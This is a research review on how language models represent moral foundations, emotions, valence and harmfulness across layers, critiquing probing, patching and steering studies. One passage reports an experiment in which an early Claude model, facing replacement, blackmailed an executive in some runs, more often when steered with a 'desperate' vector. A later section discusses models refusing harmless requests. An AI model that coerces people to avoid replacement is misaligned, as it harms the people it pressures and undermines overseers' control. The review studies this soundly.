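*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) applied the recipe to OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. The sentences came from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each foundation had its own probe. All six probes passed the 60% threshold at layer 0, which in this numbering is the output of the first block. Each probe reached 100% test accuracy in at least one layer, and none scored below 87.5% in any layer.

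This looks like strong evidence against the confined view, but the test sets were tiny. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, of which only 8 pairs, or 16 sentences, were for testing. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 16 sentences reaches down to about 79%. At that accuracy, p, a probe would still have a 2.5% chance of getting all of them right:

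p¹⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.79

In the June study, a classifier using only word counts scored 86% on the same kind of sentences with all six foundations together. Since 86% lies within the interval, a perfect score for a single foundation does not show that its probe did better than counting words. The June study's own probe is better evidence. It covered all the foundations at once, was tested on 96 sentences, and averaged about 95% across the layers. The network therefore seems to provide some information beyond word counts, but this may be only the similarity between words like "cheated" and "betrayed". The June study describes a way to check this, by keeping every test word out of the training sentences, but does not run the check.

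The probes' weights were also less certain in the early layers. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamplings of those sentences, the new weight vectors in layers 0 to 5 had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.80 with the originals, mostly below the study's threshold for stability. From layer 6 onwards, the similarity was generally above that threshold. Probes may therefore be able to classify the sentences from early layers without reliably showing how the model arranges moral concepts there.

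The arrangement of these directions could show whether the probes detect morality or something broader. At layer 7, the average cosine similarity between the six moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties, including tense, topic and grammaticality. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral foundations share a component that the non-moral properties lack. But cruelty, cheating and betrayal are all ways of behaving badly, whereas tense has little to do with topic. Six related but morally neutral categories, such as kinds of clothing, would be a fairer comparison. The experiments on moral and fashion words had the same problem. The shared component might also be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson notes that emotional but non-moral sentences would test this, but has not run that control.

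### When the same act can be right or wrong

The June study tests whether a model evaluates more than single words. It uses 200 pairs of sentences in which the act stays the same but its moral quality depends on the rest of the sentence. In one pair, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. In a third, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. Reblitz-Richardson calls this the compositional moral test and excludes 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder" and "torture".

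A word counter still scored 63%, because words like "humiliate" and "guilty" tend to appear on the worse side. The pairs come in four types, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. To control for these word cues, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of its contrasting words with the other three. On the fully trained OLMo-2 1B, the probe scored 84.8% on average and the word counter 59.8%.

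This result rules out memorised words as the explanation, but not every effect of vocabulary. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasanter words than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty". A word counter treats "safe" and "protect" as unrelated, but a probe could learn that pleasant words go with good acts and apply this to words it hasn't seen. The bread example counts against that explanation, because "hungry" is the less pleasant word but marks the better act. The probe scored at least 80% on each type when that type was left out of training. If most pairs of the bread type work like the example, the model must represent more than the pleasantness of words. A crossed design, in which no single word predicts the answer, would settle the question. For example, freeing the innocent and jailing the guilty are right, while jailing the innocent and freeing the guilty are wrong.

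The compositional information was easiest to read in the middle layers, at layers 8 to 10 early in training and layer 7 in the finished model. Evaluative vocabulary was readable from the first layers. This difference makes sense because attention first has to combine "lied", "protect" and "brother". But composition may begin earlier, since the layer where information is easiest to read need not be the first where it is usable.

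Composition also appeared later in training. Reblitz-Richardson tested 37 of the copies of OLMo-2 that its developers published from early in training, up to step 36,000. The table gives the first step at which each kind of probe averaged at least 70% across the layers.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Word-count accuracy | Onset (training step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
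| Positive and negative adjectives | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Better and worse acts, from context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probes reached their onsets in exactly the order of the word-count column. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the onsets could therefore reflect how much vocabulary helps with each task, so they do not by themselves establish that moral composition develops later. The onset is also not very precise. It ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how the sentences were split, and the test on left-out types passed 70% by step 3,000. The 77% ceiling may reflect a limit of this small model, or it may reflect the averaging, which discards much of the word-order information that the third and fourth tasks require.

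### How much noise a representation tolerates

A probe that scores 95% at every layer cannot show whether the distinction is as robust in the first layer as in the last. The June study therefore measures fragility as well. After training a probe at layer l, the researcher adds random noise ε to the test vectors and increases its size σ in steps. The critical noise is the first level that brings accuracy below 60%:

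σ*ₗ = min { σ : accuracy on hₗ + ε < 0.6 }, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

A low critical noise means that the representation is fragile. Suppose the two kinds of sentence lie 1 unit from the probe's boundary, on opposite sides. Noise with σ = 3 reduces accuracy to 63%, and σ = 10 reduces it to 54%, so the critical noise is 10 on a scale with steps 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. If the distance is 0.1 instead, the critical noise is 1.

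By this measure the early layers of OLMo-2 1B looked much weaker. At step 36,000 the critical noise for moral vocabulary averaged 1.4 in the early layers, 3 in the middle ones and 10 in the late ones. This gap gives the confined view little support. It may not mean that early evaluative content is too faint to matter, because critical noise also depends on the size of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten would raise the critical noise tenfold without adding any information, and activations in OLMo-2 1B grow about eightfold from the early to the late layers. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of each layer's activations, the late layers' advantage fell from about sevenfold to about twofold. Even the remaining difference may come from the shape of the activations.

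Comparisons at the same layer are less vulnerable to this problem. Reblitz-Richardson took a partly trained copy of the model and trained it further on one of three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or writing by Darwin. The best probe accuracy was 74 or 75% in all three cases. The model trained on moral statements was fragile in 10 of its 16 layers, compared with 6 for the fables and 7 for Darwin. Its activations were somewhat smaller, which accounted for about two thirds of the difference. After a correction for this, the difference from the model trained on fables was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91, so there is only weak evidence that moral statements make the representation more fragile. The experiment is more useful as a warning that networks with equal probe accuracy can differ in how firmly they represent something.

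### Moral features and moral topics

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral content without training a classifier. For each of five moral foundations, they averaged a model's activations over short scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average over scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention. These scenarios are a better control than neutral sentences because both sets involve violations of norms. The moral scenarios were also not consistently more negative than the conventional ones on an automatic sentiment score. The researchers then measured how closely each vector matched its ten nearest sparse autoencoder features at every fourth layer.

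The depth of the best match varied between model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the match was poor up to layer 11. It peaked at layer 19 in the base model and at layer 15 in the version trained to follow instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the match was close at layer 3, poor from layer 7 to layer 15, and best at layer 23. In the larger Qwen3-30B, the match was poor through most of the model's depth and then improved sharply at layer 39.

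A close match between a feature and a moral concept doesn't establish that the model is making a moral evaluation. In layer 3 of Qwen2.5, an "authority" feature and a "fairness" feature both seem to identify topics in which moral questions often arise. The "authority" feature responds to mentions of governments and national leaders, so a report that a president had visited a school would probably activate it, even if nobody in the report obeyed or defied anyone. The "fairness" feature responds to corporate responsibility and business ethics. To find out whether these features do more than identify topics, researchers could compare how they respond to sentences that praise a government, defy it or state a neutral fact about it.

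Deeper features can be more evaluative. For example, Qwen2.5 has a "care" feature at layer 15 that responds to the condemnation of bullying and coercion. But deeper features are not always more evaluative, and some of Qwen3-30B's "authority" features at layer 39 respond to the founding of institutions. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote these descriptions by summarising the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and people did some checking.

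Yu and colleagues also tested their moral vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They measured how far each layer separated posts about a foundation from posts about social norms. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation grew from the early layers to the end with no dip in the middle. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, it also grew with depth for four of the five foundations, although the sparse features had peaked halfway. The two measures gave different depth profiles for the same models. A sparse autoencoder can match a moral vector only if it has learned a feature that points the same way, so the sparse-feature measure depends partly on the autoencoder.

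Both measures use only the last token of each text, whereas Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all tokens. An early layer could carry evaluative content at other tokens even when the result at the last one is weak, so Llama's poor early match is not strong evidence that values are confined to late decision stages.

### Where different models represent valence

Studies of emotion show even larger differences between models than studies of moral content do. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used two open models, Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) and Apertus-8B (32 layers), to repeat part of the work of Sofroniew and colleagues. They had each model write nine short stories for each of 171 emotions and told it not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. They averaged the activations for each emotion and removed components common in neutral stories. At every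 layer, they then took the first principal component, the direction along which the resulting 171 emotion vectors vary most, and correlated it with human ratings of valence.

On the stories that Gemma wrote, the correlation in Gemma was 0.40 at layer 1, reached 0.83 at layer 16, then dropped to 0.14 at layer 17 and stayed low. In Apertus, it was about 0.09 from layer 2 to layer 16 and then rose, passing 0.7 at layer 22. On the stories that Apertus wrote, the correlations peaked at similar depths, though the correlation in Gemma's first three layers was only about 0.20. Gemma appears to represent valence early and then lose it, while Apertus appears to form it late.

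The first principal component can miss information because it captures only the largest difference among the emotions, and valence may still be easy to read along another direction. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors stayed similar through the drop at layer 17, so van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the model preserved the information. There is also reason to doubt Apertus's late start, since its correlation on Gemma's stories was 0.37 at layer 1 before it fell to 0.09 and then barely moved for more than a dozen layers. One large direction unrelated to valence may have dominated the vectors there. A probe trained on valence would show whether the information was present in those layers.

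Vocabulary might explain the early correlation in Gemma. A story about grief can mention a funeral and tears without naming grief. Because the researchers averaged over whole stories, even the first layer could pick up many such words. The study has no word-count comparison to test this.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) gave models Reddit comments with human emotion labels and trained a probe at every layer for each pair of emotions. They treated two emotions as close if the probe often confused them, and used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions. They then tested whether the map matched human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is) better than maps with shuffled labels did.

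In Gemma-2-9B, the maps from 36 of 42 layers matched the ratings, including at least eight of the first 14. In Mistral-7B, only 17 of 32 did, including all of the last 14, and the early layers barely distinguished the emotions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct resembled Mistral, with matches in 34 of its 80 layers, mostly the later ones. Both studies found an early match with human valence ratings in a Gemma model and a later one in a model from another family. These results cannot explain the difference, because the models differ in design, training data and later training. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, because some early-matching and late-matching models are similar in size.

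The task may have influenced these results. Choi and Weber prompted the models to choose an emotion for each comment, then built the maps only from comments the model classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. These were probably the comments with the most obvious emotional wording. Because the emotion in each of these comments was also the model's answer, the late layers' maps may reflect the answer the model was about to give.

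The misclassified comments help to separate the emotion in the text from the model's decision, because in these comments the two differ. In the early layers, their activations were slightly closer to the emotion that people had assigned, and in the late layers slightly closer to the emotion that the model wrongly named. This would be expected if early layers represent the emotion in the text and later ones increasingly represent the response. The shift was small, but it is more informative than another high accuracy score.

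### Does the model separate good deeds from good grammar?

English speakers call a deed, a sentence and a watch "good" for different reasons. If an early layer represented all three alike, a successful moral probe could be detecting goodness in general. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. They wrote four versions of each action, each with more grammatical errors than the last. In a second set of sentences, each action took place near an object at one of four price levels, such as a $25 Casio watch on a nurse's wrist. People's ratings of morality and grammar on the first set were almost uncorrelated.

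Many models let the morality of a sentence's content affect their ratings of its grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29. Yet grammatical errors hardly affected its moral ratings. Ratings of economic value showed the same asymmetry, with objects rated as more valuable when they appeared near good deeds. The closed models did not make the mistake with grammar, but several of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, made it with economic value.

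In the open models, the researchers computed a moral, a grammatical and an economic vector at every layer by subtracting the average activation for bad examples of each kind from the average for good ones. They then measured where each test sentence fell along these vectors. The depth at which moral and grammatical positions were most strongly correlated varied widely, from layer 10 in Gemma-2 9B to layer 21 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 40 in Mistral-Small 24B. The correlation between moral and economic positions changed sign as depth increased.

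| Model | Early layer | Correlation | Middle layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9 | 0.37 | 17 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1 | 0.25 | 23 | −0.47 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 11 | 0.33 | 20 | −0.56 |

A single direction for "good" that ran unchanged through the network would not produce this reversal, so the vectors probably capture somewhat different things at different layers. The economic vector, for example, came from contrasts such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg, which also differ in prestige. Cho and colleagues report that sentiment, rare wording and brand familiarity each fail to explain the link between morality and price. Models that had only learned to predict text showed the overlaps too, so later training cannot be the only cause.

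These are good controls for vocabulary, and the crossed design is stronger than one that compares moral sentences only with neutral ones. However, the early correlations are modest, and the table gives selected layers where the relation was strong. The correlations show that early layers mix different kinds of evaluation to some extent, but not that this mixing causes the wrong ratings.

Cho and colleagues tested for a causal effect by altering the moral component of the activations while the models rated sentences. Removing the component had no reliable effect, so they reversed it, which moves good deeds towards the bad end of the moral vector. In Qwen2.5 7B, reversing it in the middle layers made the grammar ratings agree better with people's. At the best layer, it also raised the correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties,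 such as the size of animals, did not change. Reversal may improve the ratings partly by adding a new error that cancels the old one. Even so, the improvement is evidence that the models' middle layers contain moral information that can affect non-moral judgements.

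## Does early valence in a language model affect what it does?

A probe can read evaluative content from a language model's first layers even if the model never uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to trace the information from the prompt to the reply, or alter it partway. The most detailed attempt is Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the source of the Tylenol example. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model pairs of prompts that differ in a word or a digit, and measured how strongly its activations at every layer represented emotions such as happiness and terror.

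### Building emotion vectors

The method is the one that van der Ben and colleagues later repeated on open models. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of the 171 emotions, again without naming them. At every layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If ā(e, l) is the average at layer l over all stories about emotion e, and ā(l) is the average over all emotions, the emotion vector is

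v(e, l) = ā(e, l) − ā(l)

They also ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in its activations, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. The activation at a token counts as "terrified" to the extent that it points along the "terrified" vector.

Stories that never name an emotion can still contain many words associated with it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests how much such vocabulary reveals, using static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. On stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions, averaging word vectors identified the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Using only the static vector for the emotion's name, with no stories to learn from, was accurate 28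 to 33% of the time.

Averaged word vectors cannot explain in this way the prompts in which only a quantity changes, so *World Properties without World Models* names those prompts and steering as the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

### Four tests of context

In the first test, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. The rest of the message is the same in both versions and describes a big anniversary party with friends and live music. At "hard" or "good", the early layers differed most between versions in how active the "happy" vector was. At the words about the party, the early layers hardly differed, but the late layers still did, most strongly at "throwing" and more weakly after it. The late layers therefore kept information about the marriage while processing the description of the party. At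 the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, the "happy" vector was much more active in the "good" version.

The Tylenol messages, with doses of 1000 mg and 8000 mg, gave a similar result. At the digit that sets the dose, early layers showed no clear difference in emotion, but in later layers the "terrified" vector became more active for the larger dose. This happened within the user's message, where the user writes that they feel great, so the activity can't reflect the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. The difference between the doses was largest at the colon before the reply.

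Early layers are somewhat sensitive to context, as responses to negation show. When a user wrote that they were or were not feeling some emotion, the early layers responded similarly to the emotion word in both versions, while the late layers' response fell almost to zero in the negated version. At "now", the last word of the statement, even the early layers distinguished the two versions, so they had evidently combined some nearby words by then. At the colon, only the later layers distinguished them.

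The last test used 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence refers to both again. At the emotion words, the matching vectors were active from the early layers onward. At a later "her" that referred to a calm friend, the "calm" vector was weak in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Since "her" has no emotional content, the model must have retrieved the friend's emotion from earlier in the text.

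In all these tests, each layer's vector is an average over the words of whole stories, so in the early layers it probably captures mostly vocabulary. If an early layer represented the danger of the dose along some other direction, this method would miss it. Still, the results agree with Reblitz-Richardson's probes on OLMo-2, which could detect moral words in the first layers but detected the morality of an act in context best in the middle layers.

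### "Sensory" and "action" representations

Sofroniew and colleagues call the representations in early-middle layers "sensory" and those in middle-late layers "action". The sensory ones reflect the emotional content of the phrase the model is reading, while the action ones reflect the emotion relevant to the text it is about to produce. This resembles the division between perception and decision, but an emotional tone is less specific than a decision, since a model could either refuse or grant a request in a concerned tone.

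The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. The emotions measured at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant" were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The researchers then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply. Emotions at the colon predicted those in the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for emotions at the end of the user's message.

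The emotional tone of the reply is therefore largely set before the model writes the first word. However, the correlation of 0.87 may overstate how much that tone depends on the particular message. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight prompts, and an emotion that is high both before and during every reply raises the correlation even if it is unrelated to the message. Subtracting each emotion's average over the eight prompts would show how much of the correlation remains.

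The researchers also compared the finished model with the version that had only learned to predict text, before it was trained on how to respond. The difference in emotion at the colon grew with depth, as one would expect if the later layers prepare the reply. This is weak evidence, though, because supervised fine-tuning tends to change late layers most anyway.

These emotions need not be the Assistant's own. In dialogues where two speakers had different emotions, the model represented the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other speaker's along another, nearly perpendicular set. It used the same directions when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers also looked for a lasting mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The classifier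 identified the unexpressed emotion well above chance in similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

The vectors can change what the model does. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' usual size raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector reduced the rate to zero.

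Unlike that experiment, one on the model's preferences among activities compared layers. The "blissful" and "hostile" vectors tracked those preferences about equally well at every depth, but changed them strongly only when added in the middle layers. This is the study's most direct evidence that valence can be readable in a layer where changing it has little effect. It isn't conclusive, because later layers might cancel a vector added early but not the same signal if the model had produced it itself.

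### Emotional situations without emotional words

If early layers respond only to emotional words, they should miss a sad scene described without them. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested this with 96 short texts that a clinical psychologist wrote without emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photograph and a small urn. Each emotional text had a neutral counterpart on a similar topic. In six Llama and Gemma models, probes separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, reaching their highest accuracy between 9 and 38% of the way through the network.

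The emotional texts were also more vivid than the neutral ones, so Keeman wrote 24 neutral passages with just as much sensory detail. The probe classified none of them as emotional. This rules out vividness as an explanation for the probe's results, but not vocabulary. Keeman checked the texts against lists of emotional and evaluative words, but "urn" is on no such list, even though it often appears near words about death. Averaged word vectors would be a stricter comparison, and a neutral passage containing "urn", such as one about the tea urn at a village fête, would be a useful control.

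Identifying which of eight emotions a text conveyed was slightly harder when the text had no emotion words, and in the smallest model it depended on many more layers. Keeman disabled attention in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct one layer at a time. For texts without emotion words, accuracy fell by more than 20% when attention was disabled in any of 12 of the 16 layers, compared with only one layer for texts with emotion words. In the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B, disabling attention in a single layer never reduced accuracy that much for either kind of text. The small model evidently needs most of its layers to infer an emotion from a situation, but disabling attention can also prevent it from understanding the situation at all.

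### Why an early cause need not be an early evaluation

Activation patching can show that early activations affect the reply, but not that they contain an evaluation. For example, copying the early activations for the digit 8 into the 1000 mg message restores the larger dose, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference in emotion at that digit in the early layers.

The same applies when the changed word is itself evaluative. If a message says "I was accepted", copying the early activations of "rejected" into it will probably change the reply from congratulation to sympathy. But if the user had asked for the first letter of the word after "was", the same patch would probably change the answer from A to R, and that wouldn't show that the model spells in its early layers. An early patch replaces the word, which changes everything that later layers compute from it.

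Patching the changed word usually has less effect at deeper layers, because attention has already copied information about the word to later positions and the patch doesn't alter those copies. The depth at which the effect fades therefore indicates when the information moved, which may be before or after the model evaluated it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) studies sentiment in GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers. Hatua swapped positive words for negative ones, such as "wonderful" for "horrible", patched the activations at the swapped word, and measured the effect on sentiment with a probe on the last layer. The effect was strongest in layers 0 to 3, peaked at layer 0, and varied little from sentence to sentence. Hatua concludes that these layers detect the sentiment of words. They may, but the effects would be the same if the layers only stored which word it was.

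For many changes in context, including simple negation and sarcasm, the effect peaked at layer 11, the last one. If the patch includes the end of the text, a late peak has an equally simple explanation, because activations there already contain the result of the network's computation near the output, and copying them copies the answer. Keeman's patches at the end of the prompt were likewise most effective at 56 to 90% of the depth of the three models for which he gives peak layers, although his probes had detected emotional content much earlier. These peaks don't show that the early content went unused, since they may only mark where the answer was ready to copy.

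A better test would change the word's valence without changing the word. A researcher could estimate a valence direction from unrelated pairs such as "won" and "lost", then reverse only that component of the model's activation at "accepted" in an early layer. If the model responded with sympathy but could still report that the user had been accepted, it would have used early valence. If it reported a rejection, the edit would have changed how the model interpreted the message. Repeating the test with random changes of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect.

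### Does bad news register earlier than good news?

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) claims that language models process bad news in early layers and good news in later ones. Venkatesh used 100 sets of three short messages, one good, one bad and one neutral. In one set, the user has been accepted into a dream PhD program, been rejected from it, or received an email about it. Venkatesh copied activations from the good or bad message into the model's run on the neutral one, one layer at a time, and recorded which layer had the largest effect.

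To measure the effect, he used the probabilities that the model assigned to two short lists of words as the next token:

score = average log-probability of positive words − average log-probability of negative words

In Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, the effect of good news peaked at 53 to 66% of the network's depth, while the effect of bad news peaked at 14 to 27%. The difference was far larger than would be expected by chance. It appeared in all three models for messages about academic and personal life, but less reliably for messages about careers.

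Venkatesh also reports a "flip test" meant to show that the models respond to valence rather than topic. A set of messages passes if the good message scores above the neutral one and the bad message scores below it.

| Model | Good news scored higher | Bad news scored lower | Product | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79% | 80% |
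| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

The flip rates are almost exactly the products of the two separate success rates, so the test adds little information beyond those rates. It does rule out that the model responds to topic alone, since that would push both scores the same way. But a model that recognised only the words "accepted" and "rejected" would pass. The test also concerns the model's output, so it provides no evidence about layers.

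The evidence about layers depends on how Venkatesh treated the sign of the effect. Bad news lowers the score, so its largest effect is the most negative change. The paper defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum patch effect" and the effect as the change in score, but doesn't state that the sign is reversed for bad news. Suppose a patch changes the score by −0.2 at layer 2, −3 at layer 10 and −2.5 at layer 14. The strongest effect is at layer 10, but the maximum is −0.2, at layer 2. An analysis that didn't reverse the sign would report an early peak for bad news even if good and bad news had their effects in the same layers.

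Elsewhere, the paper refers to the "magnitude" of the peak effect and reports that larger peak effects went with more negative scores for bad news. Both would fit an analysis that handled the sign correctly, but neither rules out a sign error, which would produce the published pattern of one late peak and one early peak.

Venkatesh also doesn't make clear which token positions were patched. The description of the method reads as if the whole residual stream was replaced at a layer. From that layer on, the run would match the run on the good or bad message, so the score would be the same whichever layer was patched, and any peak would be due to rounding error. An appendix instead shows the effects by layer and token position, but doesn't explain how they were combined into a single peak layer. If Venkatesh used the largest effect at any position, an early peak could simply reflect a restored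 word such as "rejected". If Venkatesh patched only the last token, which is the same in all the messages, patching early layers would have almost no effect, and an early peak for bad news would be hard to explain without a sign error.

The outcome measure is another problem. The "negative" words were "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry", and only "sorry" is clearly a response to bad news. A low score therefore mainly means that the model is unlikely to offer congratulations. Two other word lists, one of which included "unfortunately" and "sadly", gave overall scores of the same sign, but Venkatesh did not repeat the layer-by-layer analysis with them.

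Steering supported the claim for good news but not for bad news. Venkatesh added the direction from the good-news layer to 50 neutral messages, such as one about borrowing a library book, and raised the score of 92 to 100% of them. If the early layers contained a usable signal of bad news, adding the bad-news direction from those layers should have made the replies less positive. It had the opposite effect in Llama and little effect in the Qwen models. Together with the doubts about sign and position, this makes the study weak evidence for early negative valence.

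### Circuits that carry emotion into the reply

Other researchers have started from the reply and looked for the parts of a network that give it an emotional tone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and instructed the Llama model to reply with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. The emotion could conflict with the event. In one example, the model had to respond angrily to a brainstorming session that had led to a successful product launch.

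At the last token before the reply, the activations visibly clustered by emotion from layer 9 onwards. After the researchers subtracted what the six versions of each prompt had in common, a probe could separate the emotions perfectly at layer 0. This was possible so early because the system prompt named the emotion, and the first attention step could already use that word.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. Each neuron in a feed-forward step adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Its contribution to an emotion is

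contribution = activity × (the neuron's output vector · emotion direction)

Attention heads are units that work in parallel to move information between positions. The researchers disabled one head at a time and measured how much the emotion weakened. For both neurons and heads, a few components accounted for most of the emotion's strength. Disabling the top two to four neurons in each layer greatly reduced it, and disabling up to 128 reduced it little further. Disabling random neurons had almost no effect.

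Part of this result follows from the method. The researchers chose neurons that write along the emotion direction, then measured success by how far the activations pointed along that same direction. Removing those neurons is bound to lower the measure, whether or not the reply changes.

They also estimated the influence of each attention and feed-forward step in every layer. The emotion directions were nearly constant from layer 21 to layer 25, so the researchers used their average as a reference. They nudged the output of one step along its own emotion direction and measured how far the network's final state moved towards the reference. They then assembled a circuit for each emotion, averaging ten components per step. Steps with more influence on the final state received more components, but every step received a minimum number, so the circuits extend through all 28 layers partly by design.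 The neurons were mostly specific to one emotion, with an average overlap of about 6% between circuits, while the attention heads overlapped by about 45%.

A test on the model's replies avoids the circularity. When prompts contained no instruction about emotion, activating a circuit produced the intended tone in 99.65% of new cases, as judged by another language model with some human checking. Adding an emotion vector to layers 11 to 20 produced it in 91%. So a circuit's components can produce emotional replies when activated together. The test did not activate the early components alone, so it cannot show whether they are enough.

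The circuits also concern the emotion the model expresses rather than its evaluation of the event. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average over the six emotional replies to each event, which removed whatever the activations contained about whether the event was good or bad. A researcher could use their scenarios to study that evaluation by dropping the instruction, comparing the replies to the good and bad outcomes of the same scenario, and tracing which early components the difference depends on.

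## Is detecting harm separate from deciding to refuse?

Refusal is easy to study in language models because the first words of the reply usually reveal it. Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Either mistake could occur because the model misclassified the request, or because it classified the request correctly but responded wrongly. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. This finding did not establish whether the direction represents harm or only the response to it.

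### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. In a chat model's prompt, a few marker tokens follow the user's request, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's. The last token of the request and the last token of the prompt can both draw on the whole request, but only the second comes immediately before the reply.

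*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the prompt. At each position, it averaged the activations for harmful requests that a model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. It then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the request, the harmful requests were closer to the harmful average and the harmless ones to the harmless average. At the last token of the prompt, the activations instead matched whether the model answered or refused. The paper averages over the middle layers when it compares neighbouring positions, so the separation it reports is between positions, not between early and late layers.

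Another possible explanation is that the model's assessment may change between the two positions, so that it classifies a harmful request as harmless by the end. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Recognising harm should produce "Certainly", while a tendency to use refusal language should produce "No".

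When the user wanted to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed this to "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The refusal result is weak evidence, since a direction that promotes refusing words would favour "No" whether or not the model registered the request as harmful. The example of a user who wanted to make a bomb is more informative, because the model answered "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If that direction had made the request seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

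The refusal direction may not represent a decision to decline. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. A coauthor agreed that the direction may mainly lead the model to produce words that express refusal.

Some of the evidence from steering has not held up in a related model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, first found that the harm direction reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to such questions. In a later comparison with random directions of the same length, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them towards "safe", while random directions reversed up to 61% or 83%, depending on the strength. The harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, but nobody has compared that figure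 with random directions. The Qwen result is hard to interpret because large disturbances in random directions can evidently change these answers.

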